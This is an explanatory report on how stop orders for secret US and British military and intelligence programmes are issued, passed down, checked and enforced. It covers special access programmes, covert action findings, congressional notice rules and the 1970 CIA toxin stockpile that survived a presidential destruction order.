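# Oversight and enforcement of stop orders on classified military and intelligence programmes

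## Secret programmes and the forms a stop order takes

Governments run some military and intelligence programmes in secret, and sometimes a person or body with authority over a programme orders it to end. A president may cancel a weapons programme, or a legislature may refuse to fund a covert war. Oversight is how officials, legislators, auditors and judges learn what a secret programme does and keep it within its authorised limits. Enforcement is how an order to end the programme is made effective. Both are ordinary problems of public administration, but secrecy makes them harder because most of the people who would normally notice a disobeyed order do not know that the programme exists.

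In this report, a stop order is any binding instruction to end, suspend or forbid a programme or activity, whoever issues it. The term has no fixed legal meaning, and statutes and contracts use their own names for particular kinds. Most of the exact definitions come from American law, because the United States publishes many of the rules for its secret programmes even where it hides the programmes themselves.

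### What makes a programme secret

The outermost layer is classification. *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009) sets the current American rules. It is an executive order, a written directive by which a president binds the executive branch. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that supervises the system, confirmed in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order still governs. An official may read a classified document only if an agency has found her eligible, she has signed a nondisclosure agreement and she needs to know the contents. Two people with Top Secret clearances may therefore know nothing of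 each other's work.

A compartment makes that separation formal. It is a restricted circle of people cleared for one programme and closed to everyone else, whatever clearance they hold. In the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025), the main device of this kind is the special access programme, or SAP. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) defines a SAP as a system of enhanced security measures, with stricter access rules than is normal for information at the same classification level. Strictly speaking, a SAP is the set of security rules around a capability or a body of information, so the SAP and the work it protects can end at different times. The Pentagon arranges its SAPs in tiers, with broad umbrellas at the top and compartments and sub-compartments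 beneath them. In this arrangement, "compartment" refers to a specific tier, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

SAPs also differ in how much the government will admit. It confirms that an acknowledged SAP exists but hides the details. With an unacknowledged SAP, even the programme's existence is secret. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project that was once unacknowledged. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress, so only the senior members of the responsible committees and a few of their staff learn of it. The Federation counted eight such members under an earlier version of the rules.

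Unlike classification, which hides information, covert action hides who is behind an event that other people may see. Congress first defined the term by statute in 1991 in response to the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activities meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The definition excludes intelligence gathering and traditional diplomatic, military and law-enforcement activities.

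Congress defined covert action partly to settle which committees oversee which operations, according to the edition on definitions of the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. An operation that officials class as a traditional military activity is one of the exceptions, so it falls outside the statute and the president need not sign anything for it. For a covert action, the president must issue a finding, a written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one immediately, the president must do so within 48 hours of the decision. A finding must name every agency that will take a significant part. It cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute, or, apart from the 48-hour allowance, anything that has already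 happened. A finding therefore limits a covert action as well as authorising it, and people can exceed those limits.

### Fewer witnesses

Each of these layers reduces the number of people who might notice a breach. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits access to the fewest people necessary, all of whom must contribute to a programme's execution or oversight. Contractors may not give SAP material to a member of Congress without approval from the director of the Pentagon's central SAP office. Under Obama's order, an agency head may also restrict SAP access for the Information Security Oversight Office, an outside inspector, to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the programme is extraordinarily sensitive.

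A breach is more likely to go unreported when fewer people know of the programme. Suppose that each person who knows of it has a one per cent chance of noticing and reporting a breach, independently of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, the chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 23,000. Among 100 people it is 37 per cent, and among 20 it is 82 per cent. The one per cent figure is invented, and assuming independence probably understates the chance of silence, because colleagues in a small circle share superiors and loyalties. However, a member of a small circle may see more of the work than a clerk in a large department, and so recognise a breach sooner. That would reduce the effect of small numbers, but cancelling it would require a far higher individual chance of reporting.

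President Obama's executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. It encourages authorised holders of information to challenge a classification they think improper, and gives them a right of appeal to an interagency panel. No one else can bring such a challenge. Members of the public can request the declassification of specific information, but they have to know what to ask for.

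### Who can order a stop

Stop orders come from several kinds of issuer, and their legal force differs accordingly.

| Form | Issuer | Source of its force | Whom it binds directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive directive | President, prime minister or minister | Authority over departments and armed forces | Officials and troops under the issuer |
| Withdrawn authorisation | Whoever had to approve the activity | A law that forbids the activity without approval | Everyone acting under the approval |
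| Funding bar | Legislature | Statute | Agencies that spend public money |
| Court order | Judge | Judicial power, including punishment for contempt | Parties to the case |
| Binding oversight decision | Commissioner, tribunal or similar body | The statute that gives the body its powers | Agencies within its remit |
| Treaty duty | The states that join the treaty | International law | The state |
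| Contract stop-work order | Government contracting officer | The contract | The contractor |

An executive directive is the quickest stop order to issue and the easiest to undo, since the same office can reverse it the next day, even in secret. A court order is harder to reverse, but somebody must first bring a case, and people who do not know about a programme cannot sue over it. Only some countries have an oversight body that can do more than recommend. A treaty binds the state and usually needs domestic law before it binds individual scientists or officers. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each member state to destroy its biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, but the state itself must give the necessary orders at home.

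The U.S. Code bars any spending on a covert action "unless and until" a president has issued a finding, but it has no express provision for a finding that is later revoked. The sensible reading is that a revoked finding no longer authorises anything, so spending must stop. But that reading is inferred from the statute's purpose, and an official who wanted to finish a job already under way could dispute it by pointing to the wording. The text is plainer on funding bars, since it forbids an intelligence agency to use its funds for an activity for which Congress has denied them.

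### The contract stop-work order

Private companies do much of the work in military programmes. A minister's directive does not by itself bind them, so the government stops their work through the contract. In the United States the standard instrument is *Stop-Work Order* (1989), clause 52.242-15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Its August 1989 wording was still in the codified text of March 2026. The clause allows a contracting officer, the official who signs and administers the contract for the government, to order the contractor in writing at any time to stop all or part of the work for 90 days. The two sides can agree to a longer period, and the contract can set a shorter one. The contractor must comply at once and take all reasonable steps to keep down the costs of the halted work.

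Before the period ends, the contracting officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work. If she cancels the order, work resumes and the contractor may claim more time or money for the delay. If she does nothing, the order lapses and the contractor must resume work.

Inside Government Contracts' *Stop Work Means Stop Work Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes one odd result of this default. The Air Force stopped work on a contract with a company called Wolverine during a protest over the award, then let the 90 days pass without cancelling or extending the order or terminating the contract. Wolverine went back to work, bought tooling and placed a large order for materials. More than a year later, the Air Force gave the job to another firm and terminated Wolverine's contract. The purchase was unclassified, and rivals and auditors were watching it, but the stop order still expired because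 nobody acted on it.

The codified text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work* generally reserves stop-work orders for cases where the government has yet to decide what it wants. Someone senior to the contracting officer must approve the order, and it may not be used in place of a termination notice once the government has decided to terminate. Pentagon practice may now differ, because the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* (2026) required its contracting officers to start using a rewritten version of that part of the regulation on 16 March 2026.

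### Ending, pausing, forbidding and phasing out

A stop-work order suspends an activity but leaves its staff, equipment and contract in place, and someone must act again to make the halt permanent. Termination ends the activity permanently and begins its dismantling. When a federal contract is terminated, the contractor must stop work immediately, place no new subcontracts and end the existing ones, according to a summary of the rules by GovSpend (2025), a vendor of procurement data.

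A prohibition forbids an activity whether or not anyone is engaged in it. American law, for instance, permanently forbids covert actions intended to influence politics, public opinion or the media inside the United States. Because the ban applies even when no programme exists, it has no end date and no final report that an overseer could ask to see. A phase-out, finally, lets the activity continue until a deadline. The Pentagon is using one for part of its own oversight. Its 2024 instruction gives its components until July 2029 to take over security inspections of SAP contractors from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which inspects them for the whole department. Since the activity remains lawful during a phase-out, an observer cannot tell whether the order is being obeyed until the deadline arrives.

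A SAP can be terminated while its work continues. The Department of Defense's instruction defines disestablishing a SAP as cancelling its active use and management, with two possible outcomes. "Archive" keeps the old information under its old protection, with access for a few central offices. "Termination" applies when the protected information has moved to ordinary classification or to another SAP, or when nothing is left to protect. A Pentagon official can therefore truthfully say that a SAP has been terminated while the engineers carry on under ordinary classification or another SAP. The instruction also has a separate procedure for withdrawing a secret capability from the commanders who were allowed to plan with it, which leaves the capability intact. A statement that a programme has ended may mean that the work has stopped, that the special protection has ended, or only that permission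 to use the product has been withdrawn.

### Five steps

Secrecy complicates all five steps needed for a stop order of any form to take effect: issuing it, transmitting it, carrying it out, checking the result and punishing disobedience.

Whoever issues a stop order must have the authority to do so, know that the programme exists, and describe it well enough that its managers cannot read the order narrowly. The order can then go only to people on the programme's access lists. An order about an unacknowledged SAP cannot go out in a general circular, and a subcontractor who knows only his own component may never learn that it was part of a prohibited programme. Carrying out the order is mostly administrative work. A Pentagon disestablishment plan has to cover contracts, money, audits, property and classified material, among other things, and the security rules stay in force until all of it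 is finished.

Checking a secret programme requires someone who has access to it and did not run it. The Pentagon assigns each special access programme (SAP) an oversight authority, which must ensure that the work stays within its approved scope. Four of the five authorities are under secretaries in the same department, and the fifth is the director of the central SAP office, who reports to the deputy secretary. The Pentagon's instruction also allows one official to both oversee and manage a SAP, requiring only that the official coordinate with the other overseers.

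Punishment is the step least covered by written rules. The covert action statute sets no penalty for running a covert action without a finding, so a prosecutor would have to rely on another law. A contractor that disobeys a stop-work order risks losing its claim to payment under the stop-work clause, but any heavier penalty has to come from elsewhere in the contract or the law. By contrast, everyone given access to classified information is trained on the criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for failing to protect it. An employee who learns that a stopped programme is still running therefore has a much clearer idea of what may happen to her if she tells the wrong person than of what may happen to the people running the programme.

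### Why nobody can compute a failure rate

The historical record cannot show how often stop orders on secret programmes fail. Known failures mostly came to light through leaks, official inquiries and defections. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, in its edition on notification requirements, explains that Congress's interest in hearing about secret operations grew out of press disclosures of past abuses in the 1970s. The West learned largely from defectors that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued after the 1972 treaty. An order that everyone obeyed gives nobody a reason to leak or to hold an inquiry, and it may remain classified for decades. A breach that nobody discovered also leaves no public trace.

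Stop orders look less effective than they are when the record omits orders that were obeyed, and more effective when it omits breaches that were never discovered. Suppose historians know of 20 breached orders. If governments issued 1,000 orders and every breach surfaced, the failure rate is 2 per cent. If they issued 200 and one breach in five surfaced, 100 orders failed and the rate is 50 per cent. The failure rate cannot be calculated from the known breaches alone, and no public source gives the number of orders or the chance that a breach is discovered.

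The known cases probably over-represent large, long-running programmes, because these have more participants who might talk than a small programme that a few people quietly finish in a few months. Case histories are good evidence that a particular way round a stop order exists and of how people used it, but poor evidence of how common it is. Even full access to the Pentagon's register of special access programmes (SAPs) would not settle that question, since a count of terminated SAPs includes those whose contents moved to another SAP.

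## Telling the legislature what exists

Congress can check that a secret programme has stopped only if it knew the programme was running. American law therefore requires the executive branch to tell certain committees which programmes exist, with separate rules for the Pentagon's special access programmes (SAPs), nuclear-security programmes, intelligence programmes and covert action. These rules are much more exact about how a programme begins than how it ends.

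### What the Pentagon must report

Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, enacted in 1987, sets the rules for Pentagon SAPs. A new SAP may not start until 30 days after the defence committees receive notice of it. These committees are the Armed Services Committee, the Appropriations Committee and the Appropriations subcommittee on defence in each chamber. They can use the 30 days to ask questions or threaten the programme's funding, but the programme does not need their approval and goes ahead if they do nothing.

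Section 119 also requires two annual reports. The first, due by 1 March, gives the total budget request for SAPs. For each one, it must also give a brief description, the main milestones, actual spending in every past year, and cost estimates for the whole programme and for each year up to four years beyond the budget year. The second, due by 1 February, covers new SAPs. It must justify each designation, estimate the programme's total cost and identify similar existing programmes or technologies.

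It is less clear whether the Pentagon still has to send these reports. A note in the Code records that the duty to submit both ended on 31 December 2021. The U.S. Code's *Executive department* (2018) reproduces the underlying law, which lists the two SAP reports among dozens of Pentagon reports due to lapse on that date. A defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) had a section continuing certain Pentagon reports, so the note may not settle the question, but it was still in the official text of August 2025. Without the statutory duty, the committees can still ask for the same figures when they consider the budget, but they have to think of asking.

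The Secretary of Defense can waive the inclusion of particular information in these reports if he decides, case by case, that including it would harm national security. This power is the legal basis for waived special access programmes (SAPs). The Secretary must still give the missing information, with his reasons, to the chair and senior minority member of each of the six defence committees. That is at most twelve people, and fewer if someone holds two of the posts.

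As worded, the waiver does not cover the notice and 30-day wait required before a programme starts. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* supports that reading. It covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, and copies most of section 119 but expressly lets the agency's head waive the wait as well. Congress did not give the Pentagon that power, so even a waived Pentagon SAP should need notice to the committees before it begins. If only the committees' senior members are told, as the Federation of American Scientists describes, then fewer members are being notified than the text seems to require. However, section 119 does not specify what the notice must contain, and a bare statement that a programme exists might satisfy it.

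### Notice that a programme has ended

Section 119 requires the Pentagon to notify the committees promptly of the "termination" of the policy and criteria it uses to designate SAPs, but it does not require notice when the Pentagon ends a single SAP.

The original version of the law required a report within 30 days of any change in a programme's status as a special access programme (SAP), which would have covered the loss of that status. In 1990 Congress replaced this with a duty to give 14 days' notice before changing a SAP's classification or making information about it public. If a programme loses its SAP status but remains Top Secret, its classification has arguably not changed, so the Pentagon could end that status without giving notice under the newer rule.

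The annual report would show that a programme had ended only by leaving it out. The report lists the SAPs in the coming budget, so a programme also drops off the list if it merges into another SAP or moves to an intelligence agency. If a programme disappears and a similar one appears a year later, the Pentagon must compare the new one with similar *existing* programmes. Read literally, that requirement doesn't cover the old programme, so the Pentagon could omit the comparison that a suspicious committee would most want to see. The Pentagon can promise fuller notice in its own instructions, but it can rewrite them without asking Congress.

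Intelligence agencies face a stricter rule. Their nearest equivalent to the SAP is the controlled access programme, which the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs* has governed since 2022. An agency must notify Congress before it creates such a programme or any compartment inside one. The Director of National Intelligence must brief Congress on every programme at least twice a year. Each agency must also send Congress an annual list of its active compartments and another of those it terminated during the year. Agencies must therefore tell Congress that an individual compartment has ended, although they may do so months later.

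A list of terminated compartments would not by itself show whether the work had moved elsewhere, and a count of terminated SAPs has the same weakness. Congress dealt with part of that problem in December 2024 by requiring agencies to give notice before they transfer a capability out of a controlled access programme, whether to another such programme, a SAP or anything else. The requirement has exceptions for urgent counterintelligence problems and for maintaining access during a reorganisation. A committee can now compare the list of terminated compartments with the transfer notices.

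The notice rules still leave a gap when a capability moves between the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. The transfer notice goes to the intelligence and appropriations committees and four party leaders, but not to the armed services committees. If the capability goes into an existing SAP, section 119 does not require fresh notice to them either. Neither law expressly requires advance notice when a capability moves from a SAP into an existing intelligence compartment. The appropriations committees are the best placed to notice moves in either direction, because they receive notices under both laws.

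Congress has tried to cover programmes that would otherwise escape the rules. The Pentagon can restrict access to a classified programme without making it a SAP, by using what it calls alternative compensatory control measures. PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures* reproduces the law on these measures, which largely follows section 119. The law also forbids the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defence committees' access to classified programmes within their jurisdiction. This helps a committee that already has some idea of what to ask for. The U.S. Code requires similar reports on other departments' SAPs, but a waiver there hides almost nothing, because the withheld details must still go to the same committees.

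| Type of programme | Who normally hears of it | Before a new one starts | Narrowest disclosure | Express duty to report that one has ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon SAP | Defence committees | Notice and 30 days | Chairs and senior minority members | No |
| Pentagon programme under alternative measures | Defence committees | Notice and 30 days; in an emergency, notice within 10 days after the start | Chairs and senior minority members | No |
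| Nuclear-security SAP | Defence committees | Notice and 30 days, unless waived | Chairs and senior minority members | No |
| SAP of another department | Party leaders and responsible committees | Notice and 30 days | The same people | No |
| Controlled access programme | Intelligence and appropriations committees, four party leaders | Notice | The same people | Yes, in an annual list |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Written finding, with exceptions | Eight leaders, or nobody until later | No |

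### Findings and the eight leaders

The U.S. Code requires the president to report a covert action to both congressional intelligence committees in a written finding before the action begins. The president must also disclose in the finding whether anyone outside the government, such as a foreign service or a private backer, is expected to pay for the action or help carry it out.

In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president may show the finding to only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, the Speaker, the House minority leader and the two party leaders in the Senate. The president may add other congressional leaders. He may also tell nobody in Congress in advance, as long as he later explains the delay and informs the committees "in a timely fashion", for which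 the statute sets no number of days.

Congress tightened the rules on limited briefings in 2010. The president must now give the eight leaders written reasons for restricting access to a finding. Within 180 days, he must either give every member of both committees access or explain in writing why the limits are still needed. Each new explanation restarts the 180 days. Meanwhile, the other committee members must be told that the finding exists and given a general description of it, so they know there is something to ask about. The president must also record which members received the finding and when, which should help settle later disputes over who knew.

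The same reporting rules apply to any significant change in a covert action and to any significant new undertaking under an earlier finding. The Code lists what the president must consider when deciding whether an undertaking is significant, including risk to life, wider authority, heavy spending and possible diplomatic damage. These factors mostly describe an operation that is growing or becoming more dangerous. Ending a covert action is surely a significant change in the ordinary sense, and agencies have a separate duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". The better reading is that Congress should be told when a covert action ends, but the law does not explicitly mention endings, and the general duty is subject to the need to protect sensitive sources and methods.

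Notice of intelligence activities that are not covert actions can go to an even smaller group. "Gang of Four" notifications are usually oral briefings given only to the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that observers of an earlier period described such notifications as oral and often cursory, with perhaps one or two senior staff members present. Leaders who leave a briefing without a document have little to compare the next briefing against.

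### What a briefed member can do

The covert action statute lets the president limit access to a finding. It does not expressly forbid a briefed leader to consult cleared staff, but the executive branch has forbidden this in practice. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret warrantless surveillance programme. Afterwards he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without staff or counsel he could not fully evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter, which became public in December 2005, after the *New York Times* revealed the surveillance.

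A member in Rockefeller's position can question the briefers, object in person, write to the president or press for a wider briefing. A leader can also try to restrict the programme's money, but colleagues would have to support a restriction that nobody could explain to them. The Constitution protects a member from prosecution for describing a programme in a floor speech, but the chamber can still punish him, and the speech may expose a secret worth keeping. The Senate intelligence committee can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. But a senator who is not allowed to tell the rest of the committee what he knows can hardly start that procedure.

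Congressional leaders who know about a programme and keep quiet also take a political risk. If the programme later becomes public, the administration can say that they knew about it and let it continue. A written objection protects a member's reputation, but it does not oblige anyone to stop the programme.

### The programme that Congress discovered after it ended

In June 2009 Leon Panetta, CIA director since February, learned from his staff of a counter-terrorism programme that the agency had begun after the attacks of September 2001. He ended it and, the next day, told the two congressional intelligence committees about it for the first time. Press reports that summer described a plan to train small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, which the CIA had worked on intermittently without sending a team into action. The *New York Times* reported that Vice President Dick Cheney had directed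 the agency to withhold the programme from Congress.

Democrats on the House committee accused the CIA of concealing significant activities for years. The agency's defenders replied that a plan which had never become operational did not need to be reported. The law does not support that as a general rule, since the intelligence committees must be told of any "significant anticipated intelligence activity", which can include a plan nobody has acted on. The real disagreement was over whether this plan was significant. In 2009 the covert action statute required notice of significant undertakings but did not list what made one significant. Congress added a list of factors in October 2010.

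As far as the public record shows, Panetta's stop order worked. He had undisputed authority over the programme and ended it about a day after learning of it. But the committees learned at the same time that the programme existed and that it was over. They had no earlier budget, staff list or description to check this against, so they had to start from the CIA's own account. They could not have stopped the programme in the previous eight years because they did not know about it.

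### Patrols and alarms

Congress does not watch most of government closely, and *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, makes a well-known argument that it does not need to. The paper distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of what agencies do, looking for violations on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they create rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they respond when someone complains.

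McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend time on agencies that are behaving well, and they may find violations that no voter cares about. Alarms direct them to problems that matter to their supporters, and they can take credit for solving them. Few hearings may therefore mean that Congress is relying on alarms, not that it is neglecting oversight.

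The argument depends on outsiders who can see what an agency is doing, and a secret programme has very few of them. The Congressional Research Service points out that intelligence oversight lacks the broad public following of more open government activities. Warnings come mainly from insiders who complain to Congress and from leaks to journalists. Legislators therefore need to check secret programmes on their own initiative more than they do ordinary ones, which requires a reliable list of the programmes that exist.

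Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, found in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that members of Congress had little reason to actively monitor those agencies. Intelligence work brings members few votes and little support from organised interest groups, and they cannot tell constituents much about it. Zegart found the Senate Intelligence Committee less active than committees with strong domestic constituencies, such as banking and commerce. She also argued that Congress had weakened its own oversight. Term limits on the House intelligence committee removed members as they were gaining experience, and both chambers left most control of intelligence spending with other committees.

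Counts of hearings probably understate the amount of oversight, because informal briefings and staff visits matter more in a secret field. But Zegart's explanation does not depend on the counts alone. Members have especially little incentive to check stopped programmes, because a member who spends a month confirming that a cancelled programme really ended has nothing to announce and may not be allowed to mention the subject.

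The case for briefing only the leaders is serious. If details leaked, some operations would fail and people would die, and each additional person briefed adds some risk. A president who had to tell either two full committees or nobody might tell nobody. The eight leaders also have more power than an ordinary committee member, since they can reach the president directly and control much of the legislative timetable. In 2004, *Time* magazine reported that Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, had objected strongly to a CIA plan to influence Iraq's coming election, and that the administration had scaled back its plans under pressure from Congress. If that account is right, one briefed leader helped restrain a covert action before it was carried out.

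That case shows how a leader can influence a decision before the president makes it final, so a small group may be enough to stop a programme. It may still be too small to confirm that the programme has ended, which takes work such as comparing accounts, contracts and staff assignments over several months. Eight of the busiest people in Congress are unlikely to do that themselves, and restricted briefings keep the necessary information from the staff who could.

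### Britain's later look

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has less access to current operations than its American counterparts. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it has nine members drawn from both Houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House appoints its own. The committee oversees the intelligence agencies' policy, spending, administration and operations. But it can normally examine a particular operational matter only if it and the prime minister agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation and is of significant national interest. The prime minister can also ask it to look at a matter, and the agencies can volunteer information.

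Even inquiries into past operations can face limits on evidence. In 2018 the committee published its findings on British involvement in the mistreatment of detainees after 2001. It had ended the inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from on terms the committee could accept.

The British arrangement protects operations in progress and keeps legislators from sharing responsibility for them. It is awkward for a stop order, because a prime minister who knows that an operation is still running can refuse to let the committee examine it on the ground that it is ongoing. The committee may examine the operation if it and the prime minister both believe that it has ended, and might then discover that it has not.

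## Passing the order down and destroying what the programme made

In May 1975, CIA staff searching a storeroom found a poison that President Richard Nixon had ordered destroyed five years earlier. That September, Frank Church's Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies held three days of public hearings on the case. Witnesses said the order had passed down through the agency one person at a time, but they disagreed about where it had stopped.

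### A stockpile kept for someone else

The Church Committee's hearing record, *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), describes a CIA project code-named MKNAOMI. Under an agreement of May 1952, Army scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland developed and stored biological weapons for the agency. Only two or three CIA officers had access to the project at any time. It cost about $3 million over 18 years, and by the late 1960s it did little more than maintain a stockpile, for about $75,000 a year.

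The stockpile included a toxin extracted from shellfish that attacks the nervous system and has no specific antidote. As far as the CIA knew, it had issued the toxin for an operation only once, as a means of suicide for Francis Gary Powers, the pilot shot down over the Soviet Union in 1960, who did not use it. The roughly 11 grams found in 1975 would fit in a couple of teaspoons, but a CIA official told the committee that this amount could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed.

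Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and asked the Secretary of Defense to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Toxins needed a separate decision because they come from living things but are not alive. On 14 February 1970 the White House announced that Nixon had ordered the destruction of all toxin weapons and all toxin stocks not required for defensive research. Six days later a secret memorandum set out the toxin policy for senior officials, including Richard Helms, the CIA director.

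Helms told the Church Committee (1975) that he did not recall informing the White House study group on biological weapons that the CIA had any. He did not recall discussing them with Nixon in that context either, and he thought it normal to keep such a secret from a study group. The officials who prepared the order may therefore not have known that the CIA had a stockpile to mention in it.

### An oral order and two accounts of what followed

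Helms and Thomas Karamessines, who ran the CIA's covert operations, testified that they had agreed at once to end the project. Karamessines said he told Sidney Gottlieb, head of the division that supplied the agency's technical equipment, to end it and to return any such material the CIA held to Fort Detrick for destruction. Gottlieb later reported that he had carried out the instructions, but neither superior checked. When Church asked who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms replied that he had read about it in the newspapers.

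Nobody could produce a written order from this chain. Helms said he gave oral orders constantly, and that a secret organisation that had to write everything down would come to a halt. He had known both men for years and trusted them completely. His argument has some force when the people involved can ask each other what they meant, but this order had to reach a branch chief who never spoke to Helms about it.

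The branch chief was Nathan Gordon, a chemist two levels below Gottlieb. Gordon told the Church Committee that he never received a CIA order to destroy the toxins. He had learned of Nixon's policy from the *Washington Post* and then obtained the White House press releases. In mid-February 1970 he drafted a memorandum for Karamessines to send to Helms, proposing that a private laboratory in Baltimore take over the CIA's stock. Gottlieb decided not to send it, and he and Gordon agreed to leave the project instead.

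Gordon then went to Fort Detrick and told the Army that it could do whatever it saw fit with the CIA's stock. Some days later, by his account, an Army project officer telephoned to offer him 5 grams of shellfish toxin before listing the stockpile for destruction. Gordon consulted his own project officer and a scientific adviser and accepted the offer, but didn't tell his superiors. A courier brought the toxin to a CIA storeroom in Washington, where it went into a freezer.

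The CIA's internal investigation had produced an account less favourable to Gordon. Colby (1975), in *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence*, described an interview with the retired officer who had been branch chief in 1970, Gordon's post. The officer said he had kept the toxin because it was so costly and difficult to isolate that destroying it made no sense. After the toxin arrived, his chief told him to inform Fort Detrick that the CIA's materials should be destroyed. He passed this on but left out the toxin already in his storeroom.

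The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Gordon could truthfully deny receiving a directive from Helms while having heard from Gottlieb that the project's materials had to be disposed of. But telling the Army to destroy a stockpile is different from telling it to do as it sees fit, and no document shows which instruction he gave. Gottlieb could have said what he passed on, but he had not testified when the hearings took place, and Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that he had warned he might refuse to answer questions.

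Senators also considered whether someone senior had secretly cancelled the order. Colby and the official who ran his investigation said they had found no sign of that, and Gottlieb's refusal to forward the Baltimore proposal is evidence against a secret cancellation. The missing paperwork proves little either way, because the order to destroy the toxin was given orally and an order to keep it could have been too.

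### Eleven grams that nobody counted

The Army's inventory at Fort Detrick, dated 17 February 1970, listed a little over 2 grams of shellfish toxin. In a draft memorandum from the previous day, Gordon put the CIA's share at about 5.2 grams and noted that the agency's stockpile was not on the Army's list. The storeroom was eventually found to hold about 11 grams.

Robert Andrews, a Pentagon legal adviser, suggested to the Church Committee that the toxin had left Fort Detrick just before the count, probably on 16 February. That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Gordon said the Army made its offer in the latter part of the month, after the Baltimore plan had been dropped, and a label on one of the cans gave an inventory date of 18 February. If those dates are right, the toxin was still at Fort Detrick on the day of the count and the Army left it out of the count.

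The witnesses also disagreed about whose toxin it was, which matters because a stock that one organisation keeps for another is easy to omit from both organisations' counts. Gordon believed he had accepted 5 grams, and he concluded in 1975 that the rest had belonged to the Army. Andrews noted that the containers were marked "P600", the account number for CIA money at Fort Detrick, and inferred that all the toxin was the CIA's. Even if the Army had added its own 2.8 grams to the agency's 5.2, the total would be 8, which leaves 3 grams unexplained.

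The CIA did not count its own holdings. Helms believed that all the biological material was at Fort Detrick, although Karamessines thought Gottlieb's division might have a small amount. Before the delivery, the Washington storeroom, which measured about 8 feet by 10, held about half a gram of shellfish toxin and other lethal substances. Gordon had never inventoried the room. He told investigators that if the director had ordered a search for biological agents, he would have been "a darned fool" not to look there.

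### Reasons to think the order did not apply

Gordon gave the senators two reasons for thinking he was free to keep the toxin. The White House announcements referred to weapons "in war" and to military programmes, and they assigned disposal to the Pentagon, so he did not think they covered a CIA stock. His staff also regarded shellfish toxin as a chemical, while the order concerned biological weapons. The press release of 14 February partly supported the second reason, because it described toxins as chemical substances, not living organisms.

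The secret memorandum of 20 February would have made that second argument very difficult, because it renounced toxins "produced either by bacteriological or biological processes, or by chemical synthesis". Gordon did not see it. Helms said that the White House had tightly restricted such documents, and that he would have passed this one to Karamessines but doubted it went any further. The officers who had the toxin therefore had to interpret the policy from press releases, and the men who had seen the more exact wording did not know what was in the storeroom.

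The Pentagon handled the same secret differently. Edward Schantz, a scientist who had worked for the department on shellfish toxin, told the Church Committee that he could not say he had seen the memorandum itself, but that its contents had been spelled out for staff there. The government could therefore keep the memorandum secret and still tell the people concerned what to destroy, by writing a version they could read.

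Helms rejected Gordon's first argument. He had understood that Nixon wanted the material gone whether the Army or the CIA held it. He was less sure about the chemistry, and admitted that he would not have known how to write a directive covering everything Gordon raised. He said a scientist would probably define its scope differently.

Gordon also argued that several grams was a realistic quantity for medical research, which might have brought the toxin within the exception for defensive work. Colby conceded that someone responsible for such research might have had a case, but thought the quantity hard to defend. Nobody at the CIA did any research on the toxin in five years.

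### Discovery, and no recorded punishment

The discovery depended on a new director asking questions. From 1973 the CIA's leaders repeatedly told employees to report anything questionable in the agency's past. In late April 1975 an officer mentioned the Fort Detrick project. People familiar with the project believed the stockpile had been destroyed, but investigators found no CIA record confirming this, so they searched the agency's own laboratories. On 20 May they found the toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom.

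The Pentagon kept much better records. It assigned responsibility for carrying out Nixon's decisions in December 1969, ordered an inventory of biological weapons on 9 January 1970, and reported in November 1972 that it had destroyed the whole national stockpile, at a cost of $15 million. That report did not cover bottles that had never been entered in the stockpile. Andrews could find no records showing how much toxin the Pentagon's laboratories had destroyed. Fort Detrick had also sent shellfish toxin to more than 60 institutions, some of them abroad, and he found no guidance on what to do about material that had left the department.

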